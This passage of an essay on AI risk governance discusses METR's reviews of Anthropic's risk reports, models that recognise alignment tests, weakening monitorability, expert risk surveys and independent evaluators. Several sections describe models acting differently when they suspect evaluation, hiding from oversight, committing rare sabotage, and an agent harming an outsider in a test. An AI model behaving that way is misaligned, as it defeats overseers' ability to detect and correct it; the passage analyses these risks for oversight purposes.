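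METR had doubted Anthropic's arguments in two earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model may have recognized the tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence from elsewhere, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

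METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a reviewer accepts a rating because of other evidence, the company's method remains unproven, and the company might use it again when the other evidence is less reassuring.

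### When a model suspects a test

An alignment test can reveal a dangerous model only if the model misbehaves during it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96 percent of results in which the model voiced suspicion can still be informative, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and behave as it would have anyway. A model that is equally suspicious during real work also has no special reason to behave better in tests. The results could mislead if a model suspects a test mainly when it is in one, and acts on the suspicion. Researchers can look for this by comparing cases in which the model voiced suspicion with cases in which it didn't, but a rate of 96 percent leaves few of the latter. A model may also be suspicious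 without writing it down.

In the worst case, a dangerous model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, which leaves 40 of 1,000 test cases. If it misbehaves 10 percent of the time in those cases, evaluators have a 98.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it misbehaves 1 percent of the time, their chance is only 33 percent, whereas detection would have been almost certain if the model had suspected nothing in all 1,000 cases. The tests can find common misbehavior but may miss the rare, well-chosen act of sabotage that several of Anthropic's eight pathways involve.

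Good results are also harder to interpret when models may detect that they are being evaluated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training would mean that the risk had fallen, but if the models behaved better because they detected the evaluation, the test would have become weaker and the risk might be unchanged.

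The testing formulas show how a weaker test should change a decision. In the earlier illustration, a company should pause if the risk exceeds 1 percent, and its evaluations flag 80 percent of dangerous plans. Suppose awareness cuts that share to 40 percent and nothing else changes.

| | Evaluations flag 80 percent of dangerous plans | Evaluations flag 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without testing below | 0.19 percent | 0.38 percent |
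| Pause without testing above | 4.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Risk after a good result, starting from 2 percent | 0.45 percent | 1.3 percent |

A company that initially estimates the risk at 2 percent should run the better evaluations, because a good result would allow it to continue. If it has only the weaker ones, it should pause immediately, because even a good result would leave its estimate above 1 percent. A company that is already fairly worried should therefore pause earlier if its tests are weak. A company that starts at 0.3 percent should skip the weak tests and continue, because a bad result would raise its estimate only to about 1.2 percent and the expected gain is too small to justify testing.

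Safeguards may weaken along with the tests. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Multiplying separate estimates of undetected misalignment and safeguard failure can understate the risk when the two tend to rise together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model can hide from oversight. If it can, the chance of undetected misalignment is 10 percent and safeguards fail 80 percent of the time. If it can't, the chance of undetected misalignment is 0.5 percent and safeguards fail 10 percent of the time. The overall risk is about 0.85 percent, but averaging each factor first and then multiplying the averages gives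 about 0.25 percent.

### How far experts disagree

When tests are weak, the decision depends mostly on the company's initial risk estimate. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

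Whether a company uses the median or the mean can determine whether it pauses. If all of this danger falls within ten years at a constant hazard, the median corresponds to 0.5 percent a year and the mean to 1.8 percent, so only the mean exceeds an annual limit of 1 percent. A company that gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean. But the survey was about AI in general, so its results can't replace an estimate for a particular model or training plan.

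The wording of the question also affected the answers. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from one cause, human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many of these answers are probably rough impressions that would change if the same person answered again.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among subject experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the forecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent and the experts had put it at 8.6 percent.

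The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk, so this record can't show which group was right about extinction risk. It is still relevant to METR's reasoning. If the risk is low mainly because models are limited, people who underestimate how quickly those limits disappear will trust the low-risk finding for too long.

### Would poor assessments approve dangerous models?

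Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, which would be confusing and easy to dispute. They would also be under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to find little positive evidence of danger even when the danger is high, and expects companies to carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

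Vague standards would also leave room for favoritism between companies. Blocking a model because of what it might do gives its developer a reason to avoid public releases and tests that reveal abilities such as hacking. The public would then know less about what the strongest models can do.

Whether METR's October review supports continuing or stopping depends on the standard of proof. The review supports continuing if a low best estimate of the risk is enough, but it supports stopping if the company must first make a convincing argument that its models are safe, because METR found Anthropic's argument far from adequate. Maximizing expected utility means acting on the best estimate. But when that estimate comes from the company that wants to continue, there is a good case for also requiring a convincing argument.

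Westover accepts that risk assessment is important for deciding how fast AI should progress, and objects only to waiting for a mature science of it before slowing down. Besides the ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, Westover suggests banning the use of any model made after January 2026 for that research, or limiting the compute used for it, possibly to zero.

With these rules, a government can avoid assessing every model, but each rule still depends on someone's judgement of the danger. Westover thinks recent security incidents are enough to show that development at full speed is unsafe. Choosing between a six-month and a two-month wait also depends on how much danger the extra time would remove and what would be lost by waiting. Westover acknowledges that pausing too long could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first. Lifting the rules would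 require another assessment of the danger.

### Deciding with a poor estimate

The simplest correction is a safety margin, such as acting on any estimate above 0.33 percent when the limit is 1 percent. But a company that produces its own estimates could cancel out the margin by lowering them.

Evaluators could give a range instead of a single number, which would at least show readers how unsure they are. The company would still need a rule for acting on the range. Suppose the range is 0.1 to 5 percent, and the risk is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent as between 1 and 2 percent, or within any other doubling. The median is about 0.7 percent, but the mean is 1.25 percent. A company with a 1 percent limit should use the mean, as it should when combining several evaluators' estimates, and pause. If the whole range were above the limit, the company could pause without further argument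 about the number.

Independent evaluators address the problem of a company judging itself. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

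In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

METR's lack of authority is the more serious problem, because it can't stop a training run. It has shown some evidence of independence by publishing an unflattering review that Anthropic could have vetoed. The terms for the November review were also better, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. But independence doesn't make a test more sensitive, so an honest outsider with full access may still miss a model that recognizes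 it is being evaluated.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model is released. Periodic assessments could cover internal models and would let assessors regularly check whether an earlier verdict still held. If a verdict depends on limited capabilities, the next assessment should come before the next large gain in capability, even if that is earlier than scheduled.

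Triggers such as a model's age or a company's use of compute don't require a probability estimate, and they work even if the model behaves dishonestly in tests. But they apply to safe and dangerous models alike.

A trigger based on incidents would be more closely related to danger. For example, if one of a company's agents harmed an outsider, the company might have to stop training more capable models until investigators understood why. AISI's test of Mythos 5 would have met that condition. But the rule would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the test, so a regulator that adopted the rule would need to make such tests compulsory.
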